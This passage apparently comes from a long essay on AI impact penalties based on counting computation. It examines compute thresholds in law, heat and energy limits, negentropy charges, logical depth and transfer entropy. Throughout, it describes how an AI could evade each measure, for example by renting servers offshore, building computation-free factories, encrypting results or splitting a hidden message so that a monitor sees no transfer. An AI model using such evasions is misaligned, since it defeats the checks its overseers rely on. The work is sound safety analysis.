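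The theory can also establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't, because finer details of the world might turn out to depend on that program. This leads to what Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, under which an agent of this kind can never count the running of more programs as a loss, so the destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome.

A penalty on computation requires the opposite preference. Agents in this theory judge a plan by its worst case. Since any program might be running, the worst case under such a penalty is that every program is running. This seems to be true for every plan, so the penalty would again fail to distinguish between plans. About a year after the original post, Kosoy described the conflict between monotonicity and human preferences as the strongest objection to the theory, and reported little progress on its open problems.

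### One addition or 320 gate operations

Even if everyone agreed that the server computes and the rock doesn't, a designer would still have to decide what to count as one unit of computation. Adding two 64-bit numbers is one instruction on an ordinary processor. A simple adding circuit uses five logic gates for each pair of bits, so the same addition takes 320 gate operations.

The choice between these units wouldn't matter if every instruction took 320 gate operations, because the designer could divide the weight μ by 320 and leave the AI's preferences as they were. But multiplying two 64-bit numbers is also one instruction, and a simple circuit for the full product has about 24,000 gates. Two invented plans show the effect:

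| Plan | Instructions | Gate operations |
|---|---|---|
| A million additions | 1,000,000 | 320 million |
| A hundred thousand multiplications | 100,000 | 2.4 billion |

The additions have ten times the footprint of the multiplications if we count instructions, but the multiplications have more than seven times the footprint of the additions if we count gate operations. Changing μ can't reconcile the two measures, because they rank the plans differently. An AI penalized for each instruction would also have a reason to design processors that do more work per instruction.

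Programs that run other programs raise a similar question. Suppose a server imitates an older computer and needs 20 of its own instructions to carry out each of the older machine's instructions. The designer of the measure could count the server's 20 instructions, the older machine's one, or all 21. Chalmers accepts that one machine can implement several computations at once, and Shagrir argues that existing theories of implementation allow a single system to implement several complex automata at the same time. The designer therefore also needs a rule about which computations to add up, although neither conclusion makes implementation subjective.

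The problem is worse for anyone who counts every accurate computational description. Piccinini points out that a model of a galaxy or a brain can use larger or smaller cells and longer or shorter time steps, so indefinitely many descriptions may fit the same object. Scheutz (2001), quoted in the online notebook *When Do Physical Systems Compute?*, draws a related distinction between causal and computational complexity. On his definition of implementation, knowing which computation a system performs isn't enough to determine how complicated its physical workings are.

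The count can also differ between two ways of getting the same answer. A simple program can show that 999,983 is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 to 999 and finding that none divides it evenly, which takes 998 divisions. A program with a stored table of all the primes below a million needs to read only one entry. The table program uses hundreds of times fewer operations, and its advantage is greater if someone filled in the table before the counting period began. But it uses far more memory, because a table with a yes or no for every number up to a million takes a million bits, whereas the divisions need only a few dozen at a time. The question about 999,983 doesn't determine whether to count operations or memory, so the designer would have to choose one and expect the AI to reduce whichever is counted.

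## Counting by machine operations, heat and energy

A designer can measure some physical quantities without first deciding what a rock or a wall computes. On the closed site, the designer could measure the arithmetic that the processors perform, the heat that leaves or the energy present. To compare these, suppose the site covers one hectare, and the server weighs 20 kilograms and draws one kilowatt when busy and nothing when idle.

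### Arithmetic on recognised computers

The machine-operation count is the number of arithmetic operations that recognised computers in the region perform during the period. Calculating it means listing the kinds of device that qualify, then multiplying each device's speed by the time it spends working. On this count, the two paperclip plans still have footprints of one server-day and a thousand server-days.

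Legislators already use the number of operations in an AI model's training, when a developer adjusts the model's internal numbers using data, as a rough guide to how dangerous the model could be. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", and is therefore classed as a model with systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers stored with a movable decimal point). The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, an official online copy that includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, contains this rule. The European Commission can also put a model in this class on other grounds, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

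California's threshold is ten times higher. Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The heaviest duties fall only on developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The main provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* in the Argentine newspaper La Nación. *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that California published recommendations for further AI safety legislation on 18 November 2026, which do not change the threshold.

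At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the site's server would take about 317 years to reach the EU's threshold and about 3,170 years to reach California's.

The main criticism is that a fixed number goes out of date. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the EU's figure dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission hadn't committed to one, and the July text still has 10²⁵. The Act tells the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Cheaper hardware is a reason to raise the threshold, because more and more ordinary models pass it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build dangerous models below it. California's legislature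 warned in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too.

One defence of thresholds draws on the yearly review that the Californian law requires. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A count of operations does well on all three. Before training, a developer knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. Outsiders can compare the developer's claim with its chip purchases and electricity use. However, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists which companies should be subject to such laws among the choices California still faces in putting its law into practice.

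The same advantages would apply to an impact penalty. The AI could estimate its operations before choosing a plan, and its operators could check the estimate against the server's logs. This supports premise 3 of the argument for the proposal, which is that somebody can count the computation or the AI can estimate it in advance.

The laws give much less support to premise 4, that a plan which adds little computation changes little that matters to people. In California, the number of operations only helps decide which developers have duties. The law defines the danger in other terms, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. An impact penalty would use the count in place of that definition. The laws also count only the operations used in training, so a model that answers one question can have the same total as one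 that runs as a million copies. A computation footprint would have to include those copies.

A list of recognised computers will miss some computing. Light that passes through a lens can form the Fourier transform of an image, which separates the image into striped patterns of different widths. A digital computer needs about 100 million operations to do this for a picture of a million pixels, but a lens that does the same task adds nothing to the count. The designer could add such lenses to the list, but would then need a rule to exclude ordinary ones such as those in spectacles, and an inventive AI could use some other device instead. The list would have to grow with the AI's abilities, just as the list of prohibitions did.

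The count also leaves out brains, so people whom the AI recruited would add nothing to it. Objects shaped to do a job without arithmetic would add nothing either. For example, a simple coin sorter rolls coins past holes of increasing width, and each coin drops through the first hole that is wide enough, without a processor comparing sizes. An AI could spend one day on the server designing factories full of such mechanisms and then cover a continent with them, and its count would stay at one server-day.

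### Heat and the cost of erasing a bit

Heat seems to offer a way to measure computation without the list, because lenses, brains and processors all obey the same thermodynamics. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, found that erasing a bit must release at least a certain amount of heat. Erasure sets the bit to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the memory no longer records its earlier value.

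The laws of physics don't let two different pasts merge into one state without a trace, so the difference has to pass into the surroundings. Erasing an unknown bit lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements are possible, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. At temperature T, this means that they receive heat of at least

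Q = kT ln 2

At 300 K, the temperature of a warm day, Q is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one watt of heat corresponds to at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures a second. Centauri Dreams' *A Black Cloud of Computation* (2021), an article about astronomical-scale computing, gives the same limit as 3.5 × 10¹³ bit operations per erg (a ten-millionth of a joule).

A designer could measure the heat that leaves the region, divide it by kT ln 2 and use the result as the footprint. The busy server gives off 86.4 million joules in a day, enough for 3 × 10²⁸ erasures. That number is an upper limit. If each of its operations erases a thousand bits, the server erases 8.64 × 10²² bits, about 1/350,000 of the limit. An AI that designed better processors could therefore do up to 350,000 times as much computing for the same heat, and a penalty on heat would give it a reason to design them.

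Cooling the processors would not avoid the limit on an ordinary site. Erasing a bit at 3 K needs to release only a hundredth as much heat as at 300 K, but a refrigerator has to pump that heat out into air at 300 K, and even a perfect one would add 99 times that amount. The total is still at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. Machines in deep space could do better because their surroundings are already cold.

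### Computing without erasing

Landauer's bound applies to erasing bits, and a computer does not have to erase many. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a machine can carry out any computation in steps it can reverse. The machine keeps a record of everything it would otherwise erase. Once it has the answer, it copies the answer elsewhere and runs the computation in reverse, which returns the record to its original blank state.

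A reversible version of the earlier program that tested 999,983 by division performs the 998 divisions and stores whatever it needs to undo them. It copies out a single bit for "prime", then undoes all 998 divisions. This takes roughly twice as much computation but leaves only one new bit in memory. Erasing this bit later releases at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, and this minimum would be the same if the program had performed a billion divisions.

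A reversible machine still gives off some heat through friction and electrical resistance, which it can reduce by running more slowly, and it has to erase bits to correct errors. It also needs memory to store a record of its operations. At a thousand bits per operation, the record of one server-day would fill about ten billion one-terabyte disks. Bennett later showed that a machine can use far less memory, with somewhat more steps, by working in stages and clearing its records as it goes.

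Heat limits the number of erasures but sets no fixed limit on the number of operations. A reader's comment on the Centauri Dreams article points out that Landauer's limit assumes irreversible computation. Ordinary processors erase bits constantly, so the limit applies to them. The distinction between erasures and operations matters most for an AI that can design and build its own hardware, which is also the AI that a designer has most reason to restrain.

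### Sunlight, weather and heaters

Even without reversible computers, heat is hard to attribute to computing. A one-kilowatt electric heater gives off as much heat as the server but computes nothing. A person at rest gives off about 100 watts, so the ten people on the site together also give off as much heat as the server.

Sunlight is a much larger source. Averaged over day and night, it might deliver 200 watts per square metre, or two megawatts over the whole hectare. The thousand servers in the drastic plan would give off one megawatt. Heavy cloud could reduce sunlight by more than that over a day, so someone measuring the site's total heat could easily mistake a change in the weather for heat from the servers.

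Weather might not spoil the AI's own estimate, because the footprint compares expected amounts. But the AI could change how much sunlight the site absorbs. If a dark roof covered most of the hectare, white paint might reflect half the sunlight the roof used to absorb. The site would then absorb a megawatt less on average, cancelling the heat from all 1,000 servers.

The problem is worse on a larger scale. Suppose an AI covers a desert with solar panels and uses the electricity to run computers there. Sunlight that used to warm the sand now powers processors, which turn the energy into heat, so the desert gives off about as much heat as before, apart from the heat from any extra sunlight that the dark panels absorb. Although the AI would have filled a large area with computers, most of their heat would also be in the baseline.

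Laughlin, Adams and colleagues, whose work the Centauri Dreams article describes, found that heat and energy become a serious constraint if computing keeps growing. They estimate that, on current trends, in about a century computing would need more power than the total reaching the Earth. A cap on energy use would therefore eventually stop an AI from adding ordinary computers. But an AI could do plenty of harm while staying under a cap set at the power reaching the whole planet.

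The designer could ignore sunlight and meter only the electricity supplied to the computers. This would distinguish the server from the heater, but only because someone had already identified which machines were computers. Metering would be less precise than counting machine operations and would have the same omissions.

### A charge for negentropy

The 2012 commenter's proposal to charge a paperclip maker for the negentropy it uses did not require separating computing from other work. Using up negentropy means producing entropy, and a joule that turns into heat at 300 K produces as much entropy as erasing 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits with the minimum energy. The charge would therefore be 3 × 10²⁸ bits for a day of running either the busy server or the heater.

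If each paperclip is always worth more than the penalty for the negentropy it uses, the simplest version of the penalty never gives the AI a reason to stop. The commenter also proposed a stronger version, in which the AI maximises F(paperclips) − G(negentropy). Because F is concave and G is convex, each extra paperclip adds less value than the one before, while each extra unit of negentropy adds a larger penalty.

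Suppose, for illustration, that a clip takes one unit of negentropy, and that the AI maximises

√n − (n/2,000)²

where n is the number of clips. At 10,000 clips, one more clip would add 0.005 to the first term and 0.005 to the second, so the AI stops there. Now suppose it finds a process that takes a hundredth of the negentropy per clip. The second term becomes (n/200,000)², and the AI goes on to about 4.6 million clips. Its total use of negentropy also rises, from 10,000 units to about 46,000.

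The charge would limit every kind of brute force, an advantage over counting operations. It would apply to furnaces, rockets and bulldozers as well as processors, so a continent of factories with no computers would incur a large charge if it ran on fuel. Factories that ran on sunlight would escape most of the charge if the designer subtracted a baseline, because sunlight falling on bare ground loses its negentropy anyway. The charge also would not depend on what the energy was used for. Melting steel for a bridge would add as much to the charge as melting the same amount for a weapon.

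Measuring the charge is also difficult. The commenter suggested calculating it separately for each way the AI could act on the world, but conceded that a capable agent would have many of these and could shift negentropy between them. For example, it might incur a small charge for sending an email that led somebody else to burn a tonne of fuel.

Another participant therefore wanted to count other people's negentropy use against the AI whenever it had influenced their decisions or desires. The commenter thought this would give the AI a reason to see people as liabilities. If a man's use counted against it, the AI might prefer to flood his room with a neurotoxin before he used any more. If only its own use counted, it would be more likely to treat him as an ally who might do some work for little more than good treatment. Its task would also be simpler, since it wouldn't have to trace everyone's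 part in making the clips. But recruiting people would again add almost nothing to its total. Counting only the use of people whom the AI had influenced might avoid both problems, but somebody would then have to define influence.

### The most operations that energy allows

In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a physical system's average energy limits how fast it can move between two perfectly distinguishable states. If an operation is defined as a change of this kind, the limit applies to every possible computer, including reversible ones.

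The proof is short. In quantum mechanics, a system can have a mixture of possible energies E₁, E₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. Measure these energies upwards from the lowest energy the system can have, and call their average E. After a time t, the overlap between the system's new state and its original state is

S(t) = Σ pₙ e^(−iEₙt/ħ)

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The overlap is 1 at the start and 0 when the two states are perfectly distinguishable. For every x of zero or more,

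cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Put x = Eₙt/ħ, multiply both sides by pₙ and add up over all the energies. The sum of the cosines is the real part of S, and the sum of the sines is minus its imaginary part. When S is zero, both sums are zero, which leaves

0 ≥ 1 − 2Et/(πħ), and so t ≥ πħ/(2E)

The system therefore can't perform more than 2E/(πħ) successive operations a second. Some systems reach this limit, such as one with an equal chance of having energy 0 or 2E.

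In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the formula to a one-kilogram computer. By E = mc², a kilogram is equivalent to 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so the limit is

2 × (9 × 10¹⁶) / (π × 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴) ≈ 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second

Lloyd also calculated that such a computer could store about 10³¹ bits if it occupied one litre. To work at full speed, it would have to turn all its mass into usable energy, and its temperature would be several hundred million degrees.

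Lloyd's limit for a single kilogram is far higher than any estimate based on heat. The Centauri Dreams article describes a hypothetical computer made of dust around an old, swollen star and powered by the star's light. The computer's maximum rate is 3 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second, which is less than Lloyd's limit for one kilogram.

For the site's 20-kilogram server, the limit is 1.1 × 10⁵² operations a second, about 10³⁷ times its actual speed. The limit is almost the same whether the server is busy or idle. If the server warms by 30 degrees when it starts work, it gains about half a million joules, which raises the limit by roughly one part in four trillion. The electricity it uses during the day has no lasting effect on the limit, because the energy leaves as heat.

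A larger weight μ could magnify these tiny changes, but it would magnify changes in mass too. The table shows what each of four events on the site adds to the day's machine operations, to the number of erasures that the day's heat would permit, and to the energy limit on operations per second.

| Event | Machine operations | Erasures permitted by heat | Energy limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server runs all day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10²⁸ | Almost nothing |
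| A one-kilowatt heater runs all day | 0 | 3 × 10²⁸ | Almost nothing |
| A second server arrives and stays off | 0 | 0 | 1.1 × 10⁵² |
| Twenty kilograms of apples arrive | 0 | Almost nothing | 1.1 × 10⁵² |

Under a penalty based on the energy limit, an AI would avoid ordering apples but could use the server freely. If one of the ten people went home, the limit would fall by more than adding three servers would raise it.

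The measure also fails when an AI turns the whole Earth into computers, the case that seemed most favourable to counting computation. The planet's mass would barely change, so the limit would be about 3 × 10⁷⁵ operations a second both before and after.

In a similar calculation, Lloyd later found that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang. He pointed out that if we regard the universe as a computer, this is also the number of operations it has actually performed. Every physical change then counts as computation, which gives "the computation in a region" an exact meaning but also means that the apples compute as fast as the server.

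Counting only the energy in working circuits, and not the energy of mass, would require someone to specify which parts of the site are circuits. Measuring total energy would not identify them, because total energy is nearly the same however matter is arranged. Twenty kilograms of server has about as much as twenty kilograms of apples.

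## Counting by structure and information flow

A server and a pile of apples of equal weight differ in how their parts are arranged and in how those parts affect one another. Logical depth measures the computational work needed to produce an arrangement. Information dynamics, a branch of information theory, measures how much information the parts store and pass on. Both come from research on complexity rather than AI safety, so any impact penalty based on them is an extension of that research.

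### An agent in Conway's Game of Life

A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 post chose to discuss impact in Conway's Game of Life, a much simpler world than ours. Wikipedia's *Conway's Game of Life* describes it as an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead, devised by the mathematician John Conway in 1970. All the cells change together, one step at a time. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its neighbours are live.

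These rules produce some lasting patterns. A square of four live cells never changes. A row of three, called a blinker, switches between horizontal and vertical. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. People have used such patterns to build working computers on the board.

The commenter's agent can set the cells in a 5 by 5 block however it likes, and the effects spread outwards by the ordinary rules. The commenter suggested running the board with and without the agent, then counting the cells that differ. Someone replied that the board might be too chaotic for this count to be much use, which is also the problem with adding up the displacement of atoms.

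Counting every use of the rules is no better. Over 1,000 steps, the rules are applied a billion times in a region of 1,000 by 1,000 cells, whether it's empty or full of computers, so any useful measure has to depend on the patterns in the cells.

### Logical depth

The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string of 0s and 1s is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. The string could be the dead and live cells of a region, read row by row. A string of a million alternating 0s and 1s has a tiny K, because a short loop can print it. A string of a million coin tosses almost always has a K of about a million, because no much shorter program can print it. K is therefore highest for noise, which makes it a poor measure of organised work.

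In 1988 Charles Bennett, who had earlier shown how to compute reversibly, proposed looking at how long the program runs. The logical depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x and is nearly as short as possible:

D(x) = min { T(p) : p outputs x, and |p| ≤ K(x) + b }

Here T(p) is the running time of program p, |p| is its length, and b is the number of extra bits allowed.

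A crystal is shallow, like the alternating string, which the loop prints about as fast as any program could. The coin tosses are shallow too, because their program only has to copy them out. A deep string has a short program that takes a long time to run. *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives an example from another cellular automaton, a grid world in which every cell follows the same rule. The automaton starts from a simple row of cells, and the string records the state of the middle cell at each step. A short program can reproduce a million steps of this record, but it has to compute roughly a trillion cells. The record is presumably deep, unless somebody finds a faster program of about the same length.

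The agent in Life can make something deep with five cells. Suppose the board is empty and the agent sets up the five-cell R-pentomino inside its block. The pattern spreads chaotically for 1,103 steps, then settles into 25 separate objects, including six gliders that fly away. Listing the type and position of every object might take 500 bits. If the programming language already includes the rules of Life, a program could instead specify the block in 25 bits and the number of steps in 11, then run the game. With b at 100, the list is too long to qualify, so the depth is the time needed to run the game, roughly a million cell updates.

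According to *Organized Complexity* (2016), Bennett described depth as an object's "computational content", in contrast to its informational content. This makes depth a candidate for C, the amount of computation in a region. But depth measures the computation needed to produce an object, which may differ from the computation actually performed. An answer has the same depth whether an AI reached it by a wasteful route or by the shortest one.

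### The slow growth law

*What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) states a law that Bennett proved: a fast deterministic process cannot turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast random process can do so only with low probability. A comment under *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* illustrates how low that probability can be. The board would have to be about 10⁶⁰ cells wide and equally high before random debris could be expected to contain a particular pattern of 20 by 20 cells.

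An agent with little time therefore can't fill an empty region with deep objects unless it works quickly or brings in the results of earlier work. Depth is better than a count of operations at capturing that earlier work. If an AI finished a calculation before the counting period began and stored the result in the region during the period, the region's depth would rise, but a count of operations would miss the calculation.

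The law also makes depth hard to fake. *Universal Ethics* gives the example of Bitcoin, whose transaction record is nearly impossible to forge because its computational content is so high.

Vidal and Delahaye point out that two identical books together have about the same depth as one, because a program that has produced the first only has to print it again. An AI could therefore copy itself onto a thousand servers and add almost no depth. The law also doesn't limit how fast depth can fall. In the Game of Life, a deep pattern can vanish within a few steps.

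### Information storage and transfer

Information dynamics deals with what happens from one step to the next. For a single cell, let x′ be its next state and h its last few states. The information that the cell stores is the amount by which its own past helps to predict its next state:

storage = average of log₂ [ p(x′ | h) / p(x′) ]

In 2000 the physicist Thomas Schreiber defined transfer entropy, which is the amount by which another cell improves that prediction. If y is the other cell's current state, then

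transfer = average of log₂ [ p(x′ | h, y) / p(x′ | h) ]

The end cell of a blinker is live at every second step. Without its past, an observer can only give it a 50% chance of being live next, but its past makes the next state certain. The cell therefore stores log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, and its neighbours transfer nothing. Suppose instead that a cell in another automaton always copies its left-hand neighbour, whose state is set by a coin toss at each step. The cell's own past doesn't help predict its next state, so it stores nothing, but the neighbour transfers 1 bit at every step.

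Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, calculated information transfer separately for every cell at every step. They used automata simpler than Life, with cells in a single row. Each run had 10,000 cells in a random starting state and lasted 600 steps after a short settling period. One rule, number 110, produces gliders that move through a repeating background.

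They found that most of the transfer happens at the gliders. At one point on a glider, the cell's actual next state had a probability of only 0.038 given its past and one neighbour. Adding the other neighbour, on the glider's side, made that state certain, a transfer of 4.7 bits. The same calculation gave about 0.06 bits in the background, where some transfer remains because a quiet neighbour is evidence that no glider is coming. According to *A framework for the local information dynamics of distributed computation* (2008), cells in a repeating background that went on forever without gliders would only store information, not transfer it.

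This was the first quantitative support for a long-standing belief that gliders carry information in cellular automata. The result is encouraging for an impact measure, since the agent with the 5 by 5 block would also use gliders to affect distant parts of the board. A penalty on transfer would apply to each glider it sent.

### What the transfer depends on

The results depended heavily on how many past states went into h. With one past state, the default, the gliders did not stand out at all. They stood out with six or more, because rule 110's background repeats every seven steps and six past states are enough to predict it. With sixteen, the transfer was concentrated at the gliders' leading edges, and a glider that stayed in one place disappeared from the results. In principle h should include the whole past, but nobody can compute that in general.

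The amount of storage also depends on the timescale. The blinker's end cell stores 1 bit if we observe it at every step. If we observe it at every second step, it is always in the same state, so its past gives no information about its next state and the storage is zero.

A more serious difficulty arises when several sources act together. Another rule, number 18, produces a background in which half of the cells become live only if exactly one of their two neighbours is live. Neither neighbour alone helps predict such a cell, but the two together determine it. Lizier and colleagues therefore used two versions of transfer. The "apparent" version is calculated from one neighbour at a time and gives zero here. The "complete" version takes the other neighbour as known and gives about 1 bit from each side. With 10,000 cells, the background alone would account for about 10,000 bits of complete transfer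 per step and no apparent transfer.

An AI could exploit the apparent version by splitting a secret message across two routes. It could send random bits along one and, along the other, the message with each bit flipped wherever the corresponding random bit is 1. Neither stream alone contains information about the message, so the measured transfer from each to the receiver would be zero. The complete version would detect the message, but it also counts chaotic background activity, which on the closed site might include the air.

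Storage and transfer also depend on where the probabilities come from. Lizier and colleagues estimated them by pooling observations from all the cells. An impact penalty would more naturally use the AI's own beliefs, but it would then weaken as the AI learned more. Life is deterministic, so an AI that knew the whole board could predict every cell with certainty, and both storage and transfer would be zero everywhere, however many gliders it sent.

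Transfer entropy also measures prediction, whereas an impact measure needs to track causes. If one person hears an announcement a second before another, the first person's reaction helps predict the second's without causing it. Lizier and colleagues mention an alternative that measures what happens when someone disturbs the source, and they planned to compare it with their own measure. This alternative would suit an impact penalty better, though the designer would still have to choose the variables and the scale.

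### Estimating depth

No program can calculate depth for every string, because no program can calculate K for every string. A designer could look for the fastest program below some chosen length, but a limit that is too high lets in longer programs that may be faster. The estimate is then too low, and the designer has no general way to find out by how much.

Researchers have proposed substitutes that are easier to work with. *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (2010) estimates a string's depth by compressing it and timing the decompression. *Feasible Depth* defines depth for machines with limited memory or time. An AI could defeat the first measure by encrypting its results. Good encryption makes a string look random, so an ordinary compressor couldn't shorten it. The string would then decompress quickly, and the measure would class it as shallow even if it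 took a very long calculation to produce.

Depth also depends on how finely we describe the region. *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy* (Zurek, 1989) defines the shortest description of a physical state only "up to the assumed resolution". Suppose an author spent three years writing a book, and reproducing the text would require repeating all of the author's thinking. At the earlier estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second for a brain, the text would have a depth of about 10²³ operations. But a half-kilogram book contains about 4 × 10²⁵ atoms. If the description includes even one bit for each atom, writing out the description takes 400 times as many steps as the author's thinking, so burning the book would make little difference to the total.

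### Penalising added depth

The simplest penalty on depth would apply to any increase over the baseline. It would discourage the AI from filling a region with the products of long calculations, but it has two large gaps. It would miss copying, and it would miss calculations whose results the AI erases, as it could with the simulated people in the sealed box, because these leave no depth behind.

A bigger problem is that an empty region has almost no depth. If the AI gains from any fall in depth, it does best by emptying the region, and it gains more the more people, books and living things the region held. Treating a fall as zero would again allow offsetting, since the AI could clear away something deep and add a deep object of its own. The AI might also empty the region as a precaution. In Life, a useful plan may scatter debris that keeps interacting for thousands of steps, and wiping the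 board afterwards is the surest way to bring the added depth back to zero.

It is uncertain whether an agent in Life could do this. The comment under *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* refers to experiments from October 2021 on patterns that clear random debris from an area. According to the comment, a workable mechanism is increasingly likely, though not a foolproof one.

### Penalising lost depth

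A designer could instead penalize the AI for depth that exists in the baseline but not in what actually happens. Vidal and Delahaye come closest to this idea, though they present it as a theory of ethics. They argue that any agent, including a robot or an extraterrestrial, should value things that took a long computation to produce, and that its first duty is to preserve them. Works of art, scientific theories, species and human beings would all qualify. The table compares the two penalties, assuming that neither gives credit for a change in the opposite direction.

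| What the AI does | Added depth | Lost depth |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a long calculation and keeps the result | Large | None |
| Runs the same calculation and erases the result | None | None |
| Makes a thousand copies of itself | Almost none | None |
| Burns one of two identical libraries | None | Almost none |
| Burns the only library of deep books | None | Large |

The last two rows fit the common intuition that destroying the last copy of a book is worse than destroying one of a hundred. Vidal and Delahaye share this intuition and apply the same reasoning to endangered species. An AI that felled a forest would receive a large penalty if the forest contained the last members of several species, and a much smaller one if those species also lived elsewhere in the region.

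That improves on counting operations, which would treat a burnt library and an intact one alike, but it depends on the library and the forest being deep. *A Unified Paradigm of Organized Complexity and Semantic Information Theory* (2016) argues that some highly organised objects may be shallow because their organisation is in the information itself. A town's register of births is a likely example. No short program could work out who was born when, so the shortest program has to list the entries, and printing a list is quick. Burning the only copy would therefore add almost nothing to the AI's measured impact.

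Living things are the usual example of depth, but much of a genome may also record accidents that a program would have to list. *Ecosystem complexity through the lens of logical depth* proposes a practical way to measure the depth of an ecosystem. The paper illustrates the method with Daisyworld, a simulated planet inspired by the Gaia hypothesis, but measuring the depth of a real forest would be far harder.

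The designer must also prevent the AI from offsetting the depth it destroys by creating new depth. *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches* (Zenil, 2018) criticises the ethics of depth because Bitcoin mining increases the world's depth but uses up resources and has no evident benefit. Suppose a person's depth is everything their brain has computed since birth. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a 30-year-old's brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. The thousand servers in the drastic paperclip plan could perform as many in eleven days. If the penalty depended only on the world's total depth, the AI could therefore offset a death with eleven days of mining.

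Counting losses object by object would prevent this, but it would require dividing the world into objects. Vidal and Delahaye assume such a division when they compare ways of adding up depth. They also ask where an object's history should begin. A person's history could start at their own birth, at a parent's birth or at the origin of life, and the choice affects how much of their depth they share with everyone else.

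Even burning the library counts as a loss only in a coarse-grained description. Physical laws allow processes to run backwards in principle. If a fire quickly turned a deep library into something shallow, the reverse process would quickly turn something shallow into a deep library, which contradicts the slow growth law. The exact state of the smoke, ash and escaping light must therefore still be deep, much as the record of an erased bit passes into its surroundings under Landauer's principle. (This argument doesn't apply to Life, whose rules aren't reversible, since a board with one live cell and an empty board both lead to an empty board.) To count the fire as a loss, the designer has to choose a description that tracks the letters on a page but ignores the positions of smoke particles.

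With that choice made, the penalty would protect unique things that took a long time to produce, unless the AI could preserve their depth in some other form. An AI that scanned every book before burning the library would lose almost no depth, and many people might accept that. But the penalty would also allow the AI to kill a person after recording their brain in enough detail.

Zenil also complains that depth gives little guidance on everyday moral questions, such as whether to torture an animal. He thinks killing a neighbour "may or may not increase" depth. Counting losses separately answers part of this objection, because later gains could no longer outweigh a neighbour's death. It doesn't resolve the torture example, because the animal may have as much depth afterwards as before.

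The lost-depth penalty also abandons the original aim of restraining an AI that expands. Covering a desert with factories would incur little penalty if the sand had low depth and the desert's plants and animals survived elsewhere. A designer could penalize both added and lost depth, so that the long calculation and the burnt library would both incur large penalties. But the AI could still lock the ten people in a room and fill the rest of the site with identical copies of itself, and both penalties would be small.

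## Choosing the region, the period and the comparison

Even if everyone agrees how to count computation, the extra computation may fall outside the chosen region or period, which would make premise 2 of the argument for the proposal false. Whether it does depends on where the designer draws the boundary and when the counting stops. The designer must also choose a baseline, and a bad choice can give the AI reasons to interfere with people.

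### Drawing the boundary

The closed site is a convenient region because everything on it is simple to list, but an AI can easily get work done elsewhere. Suppose the AI adopts the drastic paperclip plan, which uses a thousand servers, and rents 999 of them in another country. The footprint on the site falls from a thousand server-days to one. If μ is 0.5 per server-day, the drastic plan now scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the modest plan scores 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the AI rents the servers.

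The designer could choose a larger region, up to the AI's whole future light cone, since the AI can't affect anything outside it. The count would then miss no work, but events that the AI can barely predict would dominate it. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which could disturb the weather and delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. Similar accidents could change how many people are born. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, an 80-year life amounts to about 29,000 server-days. If the AI thought its plan raised the chance of one extra birth by one in a thousand, it would have to add 29 server-days to its estimate, far more than it needs for the clips.

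Rarer events could matter even more. Suppose the AI thinks its plan adds one in 10²⁰ to the chance that somebody will build the star-powered dust computer described earlier, which could perform up to 3 × 10⁵⁰ bit operations a second. The expected footprint then rises by about 35 billion server-days for every second the computer would run. Arbital illustrates the general problem with an anecdote about a penalty written on a whiteboard as a fraction whose denominator could get very close to zero. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort making tiny probabilities of vast penalties even smaller. The article's rule is that a penalty must not grow faster than its probability shrinks. A count over the whole light cone could easily violate that rule.

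A time limit would exclude the dust computer. In the discussion of *The mathematics of reduced impact*, the commenter who considered a one-hour limit conceded that the AI could send out minions to lie in wait for an hour and then take over the world. He thought it would be hard to do this without some predictable effect outside the box during the hour. That is a reasonable defence of a measure that registers moved matter, but a weaker one of a computation count, because a waiting machine can compute very little. A dormant machine that checks a clock once a second, at a thousand operations per check, performs 3.6 million operations in an hour, which the server performs in less than four nanoseconds.

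### A bomb, and a check after fifty years

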